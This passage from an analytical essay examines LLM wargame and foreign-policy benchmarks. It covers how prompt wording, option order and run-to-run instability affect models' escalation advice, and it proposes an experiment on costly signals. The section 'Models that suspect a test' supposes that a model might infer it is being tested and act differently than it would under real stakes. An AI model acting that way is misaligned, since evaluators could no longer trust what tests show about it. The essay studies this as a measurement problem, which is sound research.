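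Both benchmarks report how models' advice changes with the state they are advising, but a study of reassurance needs to measure how it changes with the rival. Jensen and colleagues cite a study based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favored Western nations and disfavored Russia. If that preference carries over to threat judgments, a model would start with a higher estimate of Russian hostility. It could then still rate Russia as more threatening than France after both had disarmed, even if it gave their disarmament equal weight.

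### Wording, order and chance

The benchmark includes one kind of sentence that resembles new information about a rival. In some crisis prompts, analysts call the situation a threat to the state's survival, typically because of the rival's recent actions, and another sentence raises the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT and GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models. The analysts' warning never appears without the suggestion of a strike, so the two effects can't be separated. The benchmark also has no reassuring counterpart, such as analysts concluding that the rival's buildup is defensive.

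Changing a model's instructions can affect its actions even if the rival does nothing new. Elbaum and Panter used their adapted version of Rivera's game to study prompts that reduce escalation. Such a prompt would make a model look reassured even though the rival had done nothing to reassure it. Rivera and colleagues found that removing the nations' goals significantly reduced severe actions by GPT-3.5.

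Instructions can also have unexpected effects. In Lamparth's game, the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 advised firing at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when the briefing included these priorities, perhaps because protecting lives came first. Language also had an effect in research cited by Jensen and colleagues, where some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a commentary on the 2025 benchmark from CSIS, the think tank behind both benchmarks, recommends training officials to recognize models' biases and word their questions well.

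The order of the answers can make a large difference. Llama picked the second of the two arms-control options 65 percent of the time, although the researchers had randomized their order. If each order came up equally often, moving "cooperate" from first place to second raised the rate of cooperation by about 31 percentage points for Llama, about 24 for GPT and zero for Gemini. Jensen and colleagues do not consider this preference for certain positions a major concern, and their shuffling should keep it from favoring either answer on average. But a researcher who always listed the options in the same order could easily miss or exaggerate an effect of reassurance.

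Models also change their answers when just the order of the options changes. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Such instability can hide a real effect. Suppose a rival's disarmament lowers the chance that a model recommends arming from 60 to 45 percent. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 31 points, twice the size of the effect. In a single scenario, it would take about 170 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level. Averaging over many scenarios helps if disarmament has a similar effect in most of them.

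Instability can also be mistaken for an effect of a peaceful declaration. A model that is equally likely to recommend arming or restraint will give different answers to two identical prompts half the time. If a researcher runs a scenario once without the declaration and once with it, the answers may therefore differ even if the declaration has no effect. But a consistent model isn't necessarily better at reading signals. Gemini could give the same answer in every run because it weighs the evidence carefully, or because it ignores the rival and follows a fixed rule.

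### Models that suspect a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results in similar ways. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. In a variation, they told the agents that the game was a simulation with no effect on human lives. Average escalation did not change significantly for any of the three models, although GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer severe actions. If GPT-3.5 had been holding back out of concern for real people, one would expect it to take more severe actions when told the game was a simulation.

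A newer model might infer that it is being tested without being told. If it infers that the test is for recklessness, it may recommend restraint whatever the rival does. Reassurance will then appear to have no effect, even if it changed the model's estimate of the rival.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also create an effect. A sentence about inspectors stands out in a short scenario, and a model trained on texts about signaling theory might infer that the researchers are testing whether it notices. It could then give the textbook answer in the test but give less attention to inspectors in a long intelligence briefing. In the advertising experiments described earlier, models similarly reasoned well about motives in short stories but poorly in long transcripts.

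Telling the model that the scenario is fictional would not solve this problem, because it might behave differently when it believes the stakes are real. Researchers could instead bury the signal among other details, vary several of those details at once and check whether the model's reasoning mentions a test. That check would miss suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

### The experiment that is missing

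A limited search found no experiment that varies both a rival's statement and a costly act while holding the rival's buildup fixed. Lamparth's two accounts of China come closest, but they vary words and acts together and also change China's military activity. Chupilkin notes more broadly that relatively little research on language models tests mechanisms from international relations, such as communication, under controlled conditions.

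Their game would need only modest changes. Every version could include the same Chinese exercises and deployments, while the researchers independently added or removed a call for calm and a costly act. Scrapping landing craft that China would need to invade Taiwan would be a better costly act than pulling ships back, since ships could return within hours. A neutral sentence would need to replace each omitted signal to keep the versions similar in length.

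The invented percentages from the discussion of Bayes' rule illustrate how a careful reader might answer. Suppose the reader initially puts the chance that China is benign at one in three, and assigns likelihood ratios of 1.06 to the statement and 6 to the act.

| | No costly act | Costly act |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 33% | 75% |
| Peaceful statement | 35% | 76% |

These figures treat the statement and the act as independent pieces of evidence. A model whose estimate rose from 33 to 60 percent after the statement alone would be giving the statement far too much weight, while one whose estimate stayed at 35 percent after the act would be ignoring strong evidence. Asking for the probability directly would also take fewer runs than counting recommendations, if the model's estimates vary little between runs. Researchers could then use separate runs to ask the model what the United States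 should do.

Offers of inspection would need at least three more versions: inspectors come and report what they find, the United States declines a reasonable offer, or China attaches terms it knows the United States will refuse. Of the two declined offers, only the reasonable one should noticeably change the model's estimate.
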